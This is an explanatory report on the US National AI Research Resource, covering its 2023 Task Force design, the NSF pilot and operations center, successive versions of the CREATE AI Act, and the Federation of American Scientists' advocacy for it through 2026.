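# The Federation of American Scientists and the National AI Research Resource

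## What the National AI Research Resource is and how FAS tries to influence policy

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing, data, models, software and training for AI researchers and educators in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research across most of science and engineering, leads it and launched a trial version in January 2024. The CREATE AI Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2023 and reintroduced since, would establish the NAIRR in law. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy think tank in Washington, is one of many organisations outside government that try to influence whether programmes like this exist and how much money they get.

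### The shortage of compute outside industry

Much AI research consists of training large models or testing how they behave. Both require compute, the processing power that researchers often measure in hours of use of one chip. The price rises steeply with the size of the model. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the federal plan for the resource, cites published estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), $200,000 for one with 340 million, and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

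Few university departments can pay such bills. The Task Force found that access to computing and data had become concentrated in large companies, well-resourced universities and national laboratories. It linked this to a "brain drain" of leading researchers into a handful of corporations, and blamed uneven access for part of the field's lack of diversity. Black graduates received about 2 percent of the AI doctorates that went to US residents in 2020, though this has many causes besides access to computing.

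The gap has not closed. The opinion piece *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which attributes more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025 to companies. That figure is only suggestive, because companies would probably build most of these models even if universities had more chips, since they also have the data, the engineers and a product to sell. The case for the NAIRR rests on the narrower claim that some research the public needs, and companies have little reason to do, does not happen because the researchers who would do it cannot get the computers.

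### From a 2020 law to the Task Force's plan

In June 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), a bill to create a task force. Congress adopted the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defence authorization. The relevant section of the U.S. Code required the Task Force to determine whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for setting it up and sustaining it. It also defined a NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students in all fields access to compute located alongside AI-ready datasets, with educational tools and user support.

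The Task Force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) announced the launch in June 2021. According to NSF, the Task Force then held eleven public meetings and issued two formal requests for information. The first request drew 84 responses, and the second, on an interim report, drew 24. In January 2023 the Task Force concluded in its final report that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable.

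### How the Task Force designed it

The plan's four goals are to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity, and advance trustworthy AI. Most of the plan is about who should run the resource. The NAIRR Task Force worried that a single agency in full control would favour its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies support. It therefore proposed that one agency act as administrative home, paying for and overseeing the core operations, while a steering committee of senior officials from several agencies sets the direction and helps choose which resources to include. A majority of the Task Force chose NSF as the home. The arrangement is based on how the government shares large physics facilities such as synchrotrons.

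An independent, non-governmental operating entity would manage the resource day to day. It would build the web portal, handle applications, train users and write the rules, but it would not own most of the machines. Universities, national laboratories and cloud companies would supply computing and data as "resource providers", with at least eighteen of them once the system was mature. Boards on science, technology and ethics would advise the operating entity, as would a committee of users, and an outside evaluator would check the results.

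Researchers, educators and students in the United States could use the resource if they belonged to a university, a non-profit, a government body or a small business with certain federal research grants. Other private researchers would get only limited access, for work in the public interest. Staff would answer requests for small allocations, worth about $1,000 and enough for a class for a semester, within two weeks. Panels of experts would review larger requests every quarter. Agencies could also award computing time with their own research grants.

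The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, and nearly all of it would buy things for researchers to use.

| Purpose | Each year | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers (computing, data, software, training) | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity (portal, user support, coordination) | $70 million at first, then $60 million | $370 million |
| External evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |

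The rows add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down. Because AI hardware ages quickly, the plan spreads the largest item over three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. Equipment from each round would be used for six years.

The Task Force based its estimate on one agency's spending on advanced research computing between 2016 and 2021. It raised that figure because demand had exceeded supply, arrived at roughly $53 million per thousand users, and allowed for growth. It assumed that an average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing research supercomputers. The budget would therefore support a large number of modest projects. In its first phase, the resource would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run). Alternatively, it could serve 25,000 people and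 let up to 40 teams a year attempt a project on the scale of GPT-3, a model that was two and a half years old when the plan came out. Capacity would later triple.

How much compute the money buys also depends on whether the NAIRR uses government computers or commercial clouds. In an interview published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), the institute's Russell Wald wanted more detail on this point. His institute had found that federal computers in continuous use were about seven times cheaper than subsidised credits for commercial clouds. He accepted that the NAIRR might rely on cloud companies at first but thought it should move towards government machines.

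### The pilot

The Task Force had also suggested giving AI researchers immediate access to existing government computers while the full system was being developed. The government did something close to this. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF launched it on January 24, 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations. In its launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF called the pilot a proof of concept that should "ignite the level of investment needed" for the full version.

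The pilot had four parts. NAIRR Open supported general research, and NAIRR Secure, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, supported research on sensitive data. NAIRR Software focused on making tools work together, and NAIRR Classroom focused on teaching. Researchers applied through the pilot's web portal. The first applicants had until March 1 to request time on publicly funded systems such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Frontera in Texas (Taylor, 2024, *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*). A second call that spring offered resources that companies had contributed.

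Those contributions vary widely in size and conditions. On its current NAIRR page, NSF lists $30 million in support from the chipmaker NVIDIA, most of it time on the company's cloud platform, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. Such gifts let NSF start quickly without a new budget, but they also let the donors decide much of what gets supported. Even together, the NVIDIA and Microsoft contributions, the two largest for which NSF gives a dollar value, come to less than a seventh of what the Task Force wanted to spend on resources in a single year.

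The pilot has since grown to 13 partner agencies and 28 outside partners, and NSF has begun to make it more lasting. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the center is meant to widen access to computing power and other research resources. Its function resembles that of the operating entity in the 2023 plan.

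### What the CREATE AI Act would add

NSF may not need a statute to do all this, but the usual argument for one is that it would make the resource permanent. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders, as President Trump did when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The pilot survived because NSF and the White House chose to keep it, and NSF now presents it as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but they could still change their minds. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* describes the aim as "permanent, congressionally authorized infrastructure".

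The latest Senate version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would require the NSF director to establish the NAIRR within a year, rather than leave it optional. The director would also have to set up a programme office to oversee it and publish an annual progress report. The bill sets eligibility rules close to the Task Force's and bars anyone who works for certain foreign governments. NSF could charge some users fees and keep the proceeds, but would have to offer a free tier. The bill omits much of the 2023 design, including the multi-agency steering committee, the ethics board and the goal of greater diversity.

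The CREATE AI Act's sponsors give different reasons for supporting it. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), Young, a Republican, stresses competition with China, while Cory Booker, a Democrat, argues that high costs have sidelined good researchers and that a few large companies should not shape the field alone. A House version has passed its committee, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

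Passing the bill would not provide any money. Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorization creates the programme in law and may name a sum that Congress intends to spend on it. An appropriation, usually in a yearly spending bill that a different committee writes, provides the actual money. Congress can authorize a programme and then appropriate only a fraction of the stated amount, or nothing. The Senate bill of 2026 doesn't name a sum, whereas the draft bill in the Task Force's report authorized $440 million a year for six years.

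A poorly funded NAIRR would still comply with the law, because the bill makes the size of the free tier depend on "available funds and anticipated costs and demand". If Congress appropriated nothing extra, NSF would have to pay for the resource out of its existing budget, at the expense of other research, or keep relying on donated credits and whatever fees it could collect. A group that wants the NAIRR to work at scale therefore has to ask Congress both to pass the bill and to fund the resource.

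### FAS and its tools

Scientists founded FAS in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, but its interests are now much broader. In a press release, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) described itself as a nonpartisan science think tank that works wherever science, technology and innovation policy can bring large gains, and that tries to give technical experts "a seat at the policymaking table".

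FAS has no formal power over any programme, so it works by persuasion, and its publications commit it to very different degrees. Endorsing a bill is the firmest commitment, since FAS puts its name behind a specific text. In a 2024 release, for example, FAS announced that three AI bills it had endorsed had passed a House committee. Its chief executive, Dan Correa, cited the need for infrastructure to develop AI safely, a fairer spread of the economic benefits, and investment in talent. The bills dealt with AI capacity at minority-serving colleges, guidance for small businesses, and AI education, so endorsing them did not commit FAS to a related bill, even though any of Correa's reasons could also support the NAIRR. In 2026, neither Young's office nor the House committee lists FAS among the supporters of the CREATE AI Act.

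Public comments, which organisations submit when an agency asks for views, are also statements in FAS's own name, though they often answer the agency's questions without backing a particular bill. FAS does not appear among the respondents to either of the Task Force's two requests. When FAS signs a joint letter, it endorses a text it may not have written, alongside groups with other priorities. Its signature shows that it supports the letter's request, but is little evidence of how high the request ranks among its concerns. Budget analyses compare the funding a president proposes, or Congress provides, with earlier years or with authorized levels. They can show a shortfall very effectively, but pointing one out is a weaker act than asking Congress to fill it.

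Policy memos need the most careful reading, because FAS publishes these short proposals to Congress or an agency but outside authors often write them. One memo from its AI Legislation Policy Sprint, a collection of ideas for new laws, proposes that Congress create a research programme on generative AI in schools. It is written as "we", and the writers state that they take full responsibility for its content. FAS evidently supported putting the idea before lawmakers, but publishing a memo is weaker evidence of the organisation's own position than an endorsement. A passing request for public compute in such a memo is weaker evidence still. Arguments that former staff or past contributors make elsewhere do not commit FAS.

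## FAS and the NAIRR from 2021 to 2024

In August 2021, two months after the White House launched the Task Force, a Stanford University team held a feedback session on its own design for the NAIRR, called a National Research Cloud. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues 2021) lists Ishan Sharma of FAS among more than thirty participants, who also included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and both chambers of Congress. The Stanford team thanked them for their advice and gave their affiliations "for identification purposes only". Sharma is not listed as an author, chapter contributor or reviewer of the white paper. The participant list does not show what Sharma said or whether FAS agreed with the result.

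Stanford was far more involved. Its Institute for Human-Centered AI had originated the proposal with 21 other research universities, and Russell Wald, who co-wrote the white paper, had built a coalition and lobbied Congress for the law that created the Task Force. Ho and colleagues recommended starting with subsidised time on commercial clouds and testing publicly owned machines for the longer term, much as Wald would argue in 2023. Most faculty would receive a basic allowance of compute without a full grant application, and researchers who needed more would apply through a streamlined grant process.

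### A shortfall at NSF

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for supporting semiconductor manufacturing, also set higher funding targets for NSF and two other science agencies. In 2023, FAS's *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* compared those targets with actual budgets, though it did not discuss the NAIRR. NSF received $2.0 billion (17 percent) less than its target for fiscal year 2023, even after a $1 billion supplement. President Biden's 2024 request for NSF was $4.3 billion (28 percent) below that year's target.

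AI is one of the Act's ten priority technologies, and FAS noted planned AI work at the Department of Energy and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NSF's shortfall matters more for the NAIRR. For 2023 alone, it was more than four times the $440 million a year in the Task Force's draft bill. FAS also noted that in 2020 NSF turned down over 4,000 proposals rated "Very Good" or better, worth a total of $3.9 billion. Without new money, a computing programme would have to compete with proposals like these for funding.

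FAS praised Congress for giving NSF's main research account a lump sum instead of dividing it among the agency's directorates. A lump sum would let NSF pay for a NAIRR on its own initiative, but it would also let the agency spend the money on something else.

### The first CREATE AI Act and the 2023 letter

Senator Martin Heinrich and three colleagues introduced the CREATE AI Act as S. 2714 on July 27, 2023, and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the House version, H.R. 5077, a day later. Eshoo said the sponsors had "stuck pretty much" to the Task Force's recommendations (Henshall, *The U.S. Just Took a Crucial Step Toward Democratizing AI Access*, 2024).

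The original text in the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) kept the Task Force's steering committee, operating entity and outside evaluator. It also required NSF to reserve "a significant percentage" of the computing for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety or other topics in the public interest. It did not specify how much money Congress should provide.

FAS supported the bill, but the two endorsement lists that accompanied it are incomplete and omit FAS. When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Office of Senator Cory Booker named supporters including Microsoft, Anthropic, NSF, the technology industry group TechNet and the non-profit SeedAI. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google, IBM, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Center for AI Policy.

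On November 15, 2023, FAS and twelve other organisations wrote to members of the House, urging them to cosponsor H.R. 5077 and work to pass it. Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group that also signed, published the letter. FAS is listed second, after TechNet, and the other eleven follow in alphabetical order, so FAS may have helped to organise the effort, though the letter does not describe each signatory's role. Most of the other signatories represent technology companies or start-ups. Exceptions include IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

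The coalition made two main arguments. One was that the high cost of computing and the difficulty of getting good data hold back start-ups, smaller public universities and community colleges, which cannot give students enough hands-on training. The other was competition with China, whose annual investment in AI the signatories expected to reach $27 billion by 2026. The NAIRR would directly address the first problem. The argument about China supports the NAIRR less directly, because a forecast of a country's total AI spending does not show how much American competitiveness depends on computing for academics.

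The signatories asked House members to move the bill "toward the top" of their priorities. They did not ask for an appropriation, so FAS had now publicly supported creating the NAIRR in law without saying how much Congress should spend on it.

### Kaushik on the pilot

On January 26, 2024, two days after NSF launched the pilot, TIME published comments by Divyansh Kaushik, then FAS's associate director for emerging technologies and national security. Kaushik, who had also advised the Task Force, according to Henshall, welcomed the pilot but considered it insufficient. He said that Congress must both authorize and fund the NAIRR. He thought most lawmakers were in favour, saying there was "not really any opposition."

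Kaushik also wanted the government to expand its own access to computing power. He suggested building new supercomputers along the lines of a 2023 Department of Energy report that Senator Joe Manchin backed. This went beyond the NAIRR, which would mostly share access to machines that other institutions and companies run.

TIME identified Kaushik by his post at FAS, but he was giving an interview, not issuing a statement for the organisation. His comments on authorization repeated what FAS had already requested in writing.

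### A campaign for NIST and fifteen memos

FAS was more prominent that spring in a campaign to fund NIST. On April 23, 2024, it and four other groups sent congressional appropriators a letter with more than 80 signatories, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union. The groups asked Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI-related work in fiscal year 2025, including work at the new U.S. AI Safety Institute. In a press release, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) described itself as one of the letter's leaders. Dan Correa warned that "to pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake".

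The NIST letter went to the committees that write spending bills and specified an amount, whereas the coalition for the CREATE AI Act had asked House members to support an authorization. The NIST request was about a ninth of the annual sum that the House Science Committee later approved for the NAIRR. NIST's work overlaps with the NAIRR's purposes because methods for testing AI systems are useful to academic researchers, but the money would not have bought those researchers computing time.

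FAS was also running its AI Legislation Policy Sprint. Its call for proposals, *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, invited researchers, lawyers, teachers and others to submit ideas by March 29. FAS offered successful applicants help from its staff and $1,500 for each accepted proposal, and it hoped to arrange for them to pitch their ideas to congressional staff. It wanted applicants to consider questions such as how to fund "trustworthy" AI research and how far Congress should write existing AI policy into law. A memo on the NAIRR could have addressed either question.

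None of the 15 finished memos has the NAIRR as its main subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) groups them by theme. Six are about education, including proposals for an AI training programme for teachers and a national centre for AI in schools. Four are about research and innovation, and propose a foundation to support NIST, visas for AI entrepreneurs, shared classified workspaces for defence contractors, and a safe harbour for independent researchers who study AI systems in good faith. Three are about trust and safety, including a proposal for a system for reporting AI incidents. The other two are about health, and one proposes standards for sharing the data that researchers use to develop medical models.

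The safe harbour and the data standards come closest to the NAIRR's aims. They would help researchers with legal risk and access to data, problems that more chips would not solve. The lack of a NAIRR memo is weak evidence that FAS had lost interest, because FAS had asked outsiders for fresh proposals and the NAIRR already had a detailed federal plan and a bill in each chamber.

### Two committees, two versions of the bill

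Both versions of the CREATE AI Act got through committee in 2024. On July 31, the Senate committee approved S. 2714 and nine other AI bills with bipartisan support, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The House Science Committee met on September 11 to amend and vote on bills, and approved nine by voice vote, including H.R. 5077. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had replaced that bill's text with the version in her *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024).

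The two committees' versions differed on some basic points.

| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to create the NAIRR | NSF must establish it within a year | NSF must establish it if its director finds the pilot successful and funds are available |
| Authorized money | None | $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030 |
| Role of other agencies | An NSF office consults them on the budget | A steering subcommittee of several agencies reviews the budget and helps choose resources |

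The House authorization was $2.58 billion, almost exactly the Task Force's estimate. But Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and NSF's director could have avoided creating the NAIRR by judging the pilot unsuccessful. The Senate committee's version included a firmer requirement to create the NAIRR but authorized no funds for it. That version had also dropped the Task Force's steering committee, which Lofgren kept.

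The original Senate bill required NSF to give priority to projects on safety, ethics and similar subjects when demand exceeded supply. Lofgren's text weakened this preference for research in the public interest by providing that NSF "may" do so. Lofgren said her changes would give NSF more flexibility and encourage outreach to groups underrepresented in science, according to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the markup, *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024).

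### The three bills FAS celebrated

Coverage of the markup featured the NAIRR prominently. Axios (2024) mentioned the CREATE AI Act in its opening sentence, and DLA Piper put the $2.6 billion near the top of its summary. The next day, FAS issued a press release about three other bills, which it had endorsed. The release did not mention the CREATE AI Act.

The release from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gets one of the bill numbers wrong. It lists H.R. 9403 twice under different names, as the Expanding AI Voices Act, sponsored by Representatives Vince Fong and Andrea Salinas, and as the "Expand AI Act," sponsored by Valerie Foushee and Frank Lucas. Both names refer to the same bill. The House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* lists H.R. 9403 as the Expanding AI Voices Act and H.R. 9402 as the NSF AI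 Education Act. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, Lucas confirms that he and Foushee sponsored the first and that Fong and Salinas sponsored the second. The rest of the release makes clear that FAS had endorsed both bills, along with the Small Business AI Act, H.R. 9197.

The Expanding AI Voices Act would have done the most for research capacity. It would have written into law and enlarged ExpandAI, an NSF programme that helps minority-serving institutions, including historically Black and tribal colleges, build up their work on AI. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) expected institutions to use the awards to develop research programmes, recruit faculty and run workshops. Lucas wanted to keep AI research from being confined to the top 100 research universities. The bill shared a goal with the NAIRR but addressed a shortage of faculty and research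 programmes rather than computing time. A college with no AI faculty could make little use of free computing time, and newly hired faculty could do only limited work without it.

The NSF AI Education Act was mainly about training. It would have let NSF award scholarships for studying AI in fields such as agriculture and advanced manufacturing, and fellowships to teachers and school counsellors. It would also have encouraged applications from rural and tribal institutions and created centres of AI excellence at community colleges. According to LegiStorm's *H.R. 9402, NSF AI Education Act of 2024* (2024), the bill also covered some research awards. FAS said the bill fitted its commitment to science education and equity.

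The Small Business AI Act had the weakest connection to research. It directed NIST to write guidance for small firms, such as case studies, benchmarks and descriptions of good practice, and to connect them with existing federal materials. FAS supported it as a way to broaden the use of AI and promote economic development. Clara Langevin, FAS's AI policy specialist, said the act would help small businesses use AI safely, and that the two NSF bills would give underrepresented people more say in how AI develops.

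FAS gave no reason for leaving out the CREATE AI Act. It had signed a letter supporting the bill ten months earlier, so the omission is hardly a sign of opposition. The release also left out the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the committee approved at the same markup and which would have established NIST's AI Safety Institute in law under a new name. FAS had helped lead the campaign to fund NIST's AI work five months earlier. Its list of endorsements evidently did not cover everything it supported.

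### The second letter and the end of the bill

Two weeks after the markup, FAS signed another letter supporting the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077). On September 26, a coalition of 14 organisations led by TechNet wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, asking the House to pass the bill before the end of the Congress, either on its own or as part of must-pass legislation.

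SIIA (2024), a software industry association, published the letter, much of which repeated the previous year's text. The coalition updated the forecast for China to $38 billion by 2027 and noted that the bill had 67 cosponsors. It also argued that the pilot was "already on the path to success", citing the 13 federal agencies and 26 outside partners that had contributed. Those numbers show that agencies and companies were willing to donate resources, but are little evidence of what researchers had achieved with them. The signatories asked the House to pass the bill but did not mention the $430 million a year that the House committee had just authorized in it.

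The House never voted on H.R. 5077. BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* records no progress after the September markup and lists the bill as dead on January 3, 2025, when the Congress ended. The Senate version moved one step further on December 17, 2024, when the Commerce Committee formally sent it to the full Senate and it joined the calendar of bills awaiting a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*. The Senate did not take it up in the roughly two weeks that remained.

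Kaushik's remark about the lack of opposition was broadly accurate, since both committees approved the bill with bipartisan support. After the markup, DLA Piper warned that the political calendar threatened the nine House bills more than controversy did. The firm and the coalition both saw a larger end-of-year package as a possible route to passage. No such package included the CREATE AI Act, and its supporters had to start again in the next Congress.

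## FAS and the NAIRR in 2025 and 2026

The NAIRR pilot outlasted both the first CREATE AI Act and the executive order under which NSF launched it, and by the summer of 2025 the Trump administration had adopted it.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after considering more than 10,000 public comments, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The plan recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation to take the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. In September, NSF cited that recommendation in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), its call for bids to run the operation. Because the White House considered so many comments, no single outside group can claim much credit for the plan's NAIRR recommendation.

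NSF also described the programme differently. The Task Force's four goals had included a more diverse pool of talent. NSF's 2025 list left this out and consisted of faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, greater capacity, and progress on "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Supporters in Congress made a similar adjustment. Mike Rounds, a Republican sponsor of the Senate bill, said the bill would help the NAIRR meet the objectives of Trump's plan.

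### The operations center

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, as Kelley reports, so NSF needed an organisation to turn it into a lasting service. NSF's solicitation for the planned center offered one award of up to $35 million for the whole period of up to five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) overstated the cost as $35 million annually, or as much as $175 million in total.

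*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award matches the solicitation and averages $7 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the Task Force wanted to spend on its operating entity.

The two institutions will build a single web portal for the NAIRR, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources. They will also gradually take over work that separate teams do for the pilot, and set up a user forum that will elect its own chair and board. NSF expects them to link the NAIRR with its programmes for regional computing hubs and scientific data. After two years, NSF will review the center's performance and agree further milestones. It can renew the award for another five years, but continued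 funding depends on performance, NAIRR priorities and the money available.

NSF barred the center from using the award to acquire or operate computers for researchers' projects, and from holding competitions to select and fund new resources. The center can make existing computers easier to find and use, but the amount of compute available to researchers still depends on NSF's other spending, other agencies and donors.

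### The fight over NSF's budget

When FAS analysed NSF's budget in 2023, the problem was that Congress had not raised it as fast as the CHIPS and Science Act envisaged. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut it from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead enacted about $8.75 billion in January 2026, a cut of roughly 3 percent. The administration proposed another cut for 2027.

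These totals matter to the NAIRR because neither current version of the CREATE AI Act, as introduced, sets aside money for it. The $440 million a year in the Task Force's draft bill would have taken about 5 percent of the NSF budget that Congress enacted for 2026, but about 11 percent of the one the administration requested. Even NSF leaders who strongly supported the NAIRR would have found it very hard to justify 11 percent to the researchers whose grants they were cutting.

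The Senate's appropriators have been friendlier to NSF. The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses support for AI research at NSF and promises "targeted investments" in the agency's core research. Supporting NSF as a whole is easier than funding the NAIRR on the scale its planners envisioned. According to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, Heinrich put $30 million for the NAIRR into the Senate's spending bill for fiscal year 2025. That was about a fifteenth of the Task Force's annual figure. Congress never passed the bill and instead funded the government that year mainly by extending existing budgets.

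### Two designs for the same resource

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (H.R. 2385) in the House on March 26, 2025. The Senate version, S. 4441, followed on April 29, 2026. Both bills would give NSF a year to establish the NAIRR, but the House bill keeps far more of the Task Force's design.

| | H.R. 2385, as introduced | S. 4441, as introduced |
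|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | A subcommittee of several agencies, chaired by the White House science office, approves the operating plan and reviews the budget | An NSF office sets policies and develops the budget |
| Daily operations | NSF must choose an outside operating entity | NSF may delegate tasks to outside organisations as needed |
| Eligible organisations | Universities, non-profits, executive agencies, federally funded research centres, and small businesses with federal funding | The same groups, plus Congress and agencies of the legislative and judicial branches |
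| Safety, ethics and other public-interest research | Receives "a significant percentage" of computing, and priority when demand exceeds supply | No reserved share or priority |
| Authorized sum | None | None |

The House design would give other agencies a real say over the NAIRR, as the Task Force wanted. It would also give the White House more influence, because the president's science adviser would chair the subcommittee and choose its members. The Senate design is simpler and closer to current practice. NSF already plans to oversee the operations center from the kind of office S. 4441 describes, and partner agencies already sit on a NAIRR steering committee. S. 4441 would write the NSF office into law but leave the committee without statutory protection.

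The difference over public-interest research may matter more to users. Under H.R. 2385, a university team testing whether a model is safe would have a legal claim to priority over a team building a commercial application. Under S. 4441, NSF could give the first team priority but would not have to. The Senate sponsors added a requirement that NSF encourage users to make software developed with the NAIRR open source.

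The sponsors' press releases blur these differences. Heinrich's office lists four goals for S. 4441, including better access for groups underrepresented in science and support for testing AI systems. The bill's text lists only two purposes, advancing AI research and developing the workforce's AI skills. It doesn't mention underrepresented groups or make testing AI systems a goal, although testbeds are among the resources NSF would have to provide. In Senator Todd Young's release, Daniel Colson of the advocacy group AI Policy Network says the bill would "better resource the alignment research" needed to keep control of advanced AI. It could do so only if NSF awarded computing time to alignment researchers.

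### Would the House version run on donations?

When Obernolte and Beyer introduced H.R. 2385, the government technology news site MeriTalk (2025) reported that the NAIRR would operate on donations from agencies and companies "instead of requiring new Federal funding". MeriTalk linked this to the administration's drive to cut spending.

This has some basis. The bill's funding section is a single sentence that allows the NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from the private sector. The bill also lets each agency on the steering subcommittee contribute resources or money. It does not specify a sum for Congress to appropriate, whereas the version the House committee approved in 2024 authorized $430 million a year.

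H.R. 2385 allows donations, but it is written on the assumption that Congress will provide some of the money. The bill makes the minimum set of computing, data and training "subject to the availability of appropriations" and ties the size of the free tier to "appropriated funds", which would make little sense if the sponsors expected donors to pay for everything. MeriTalk was right that the bill does not require new federal money. If Congress provided none, the NAIRR could end up relying on gifts by default, much as the pilot does for a good part of its resources.

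### A unanimous vote and a contested package

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 29–0 on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte told colleagues that as the computing needed for advanced AI grows, research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". He wanted universities to be able to continue this research too.

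At the same meeting, members discussed a bill that would establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, and authorize $20 million a year for it. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for CAISI for 2026. If lawmakers hesitate over sums of this size, a unanimous vote to establish the NAIRR is weak evidence that they would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it.

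In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also published a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would establish the NAIRR with a steering subcommittee and allow it to accept private donations, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It would also involve the NAIRR in a programme that tests AI systems for security risks, including their potential use in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological weapons.

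A small programme can become law as part of a large package, but this package is controversial because it also contains a three-year federal override of state AI laws. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the draft and singled out the NAIRR for praise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the CREATE AI Act, attacked the override as a gift to large technology companies. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The NAIRR's supporters would find it easier to stay united behind the separate bill, provided they could get it onto the House floor.

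Neither bill has become law. The House Science Committee lists no step for H.R. 2385 after the committee vote, and the American Institute of Physics tracker *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) records nothing for S. 4441 after its introduction. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections dealt with electricity costs. Both versions of the CREATE AI Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

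### What FAS did

FAS's work in these years included defending the grant system that the NAIRR depends on. In the summer of 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the White House, was preparing new rules for federal grants. In *FAS Comment RE*, FAS urged OMB to reconsider them. It objected to a requirement that political appointees review every discretionary award before an agency issues it, and that they not defer to expert reviewers. FAS agreed that the existing review process had become slow and too risk-averse, but thought a political check would make it less predictable.

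FAS also opposed a proposal to let agencies cancel grants that no longer served their priorities or the national interest. If OMB insisted on this power, FAS wanted agencies to give factual reasons and 90 days' notice, and to allow appeals. FAS calculated that new limits on paying for publication could affect $125 million to $185 million a year in costs on NSF research awards alone.

The comment covers federal grants in general, but one request is directly relevant to the operations center. The new rules were due to take effect on October 1, 2026, a month after NSF announced the center's award. FAS asked OMB to apply the rules only to later awards, and to state that routine yearly funding would not bring older awards under them. Without that assurance, the center's next instalment might expose it to cancellation on the new grounds. The protection would be limited, since NSF has already made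 the center's funding depend on the agency's priorities for the NAIRR.

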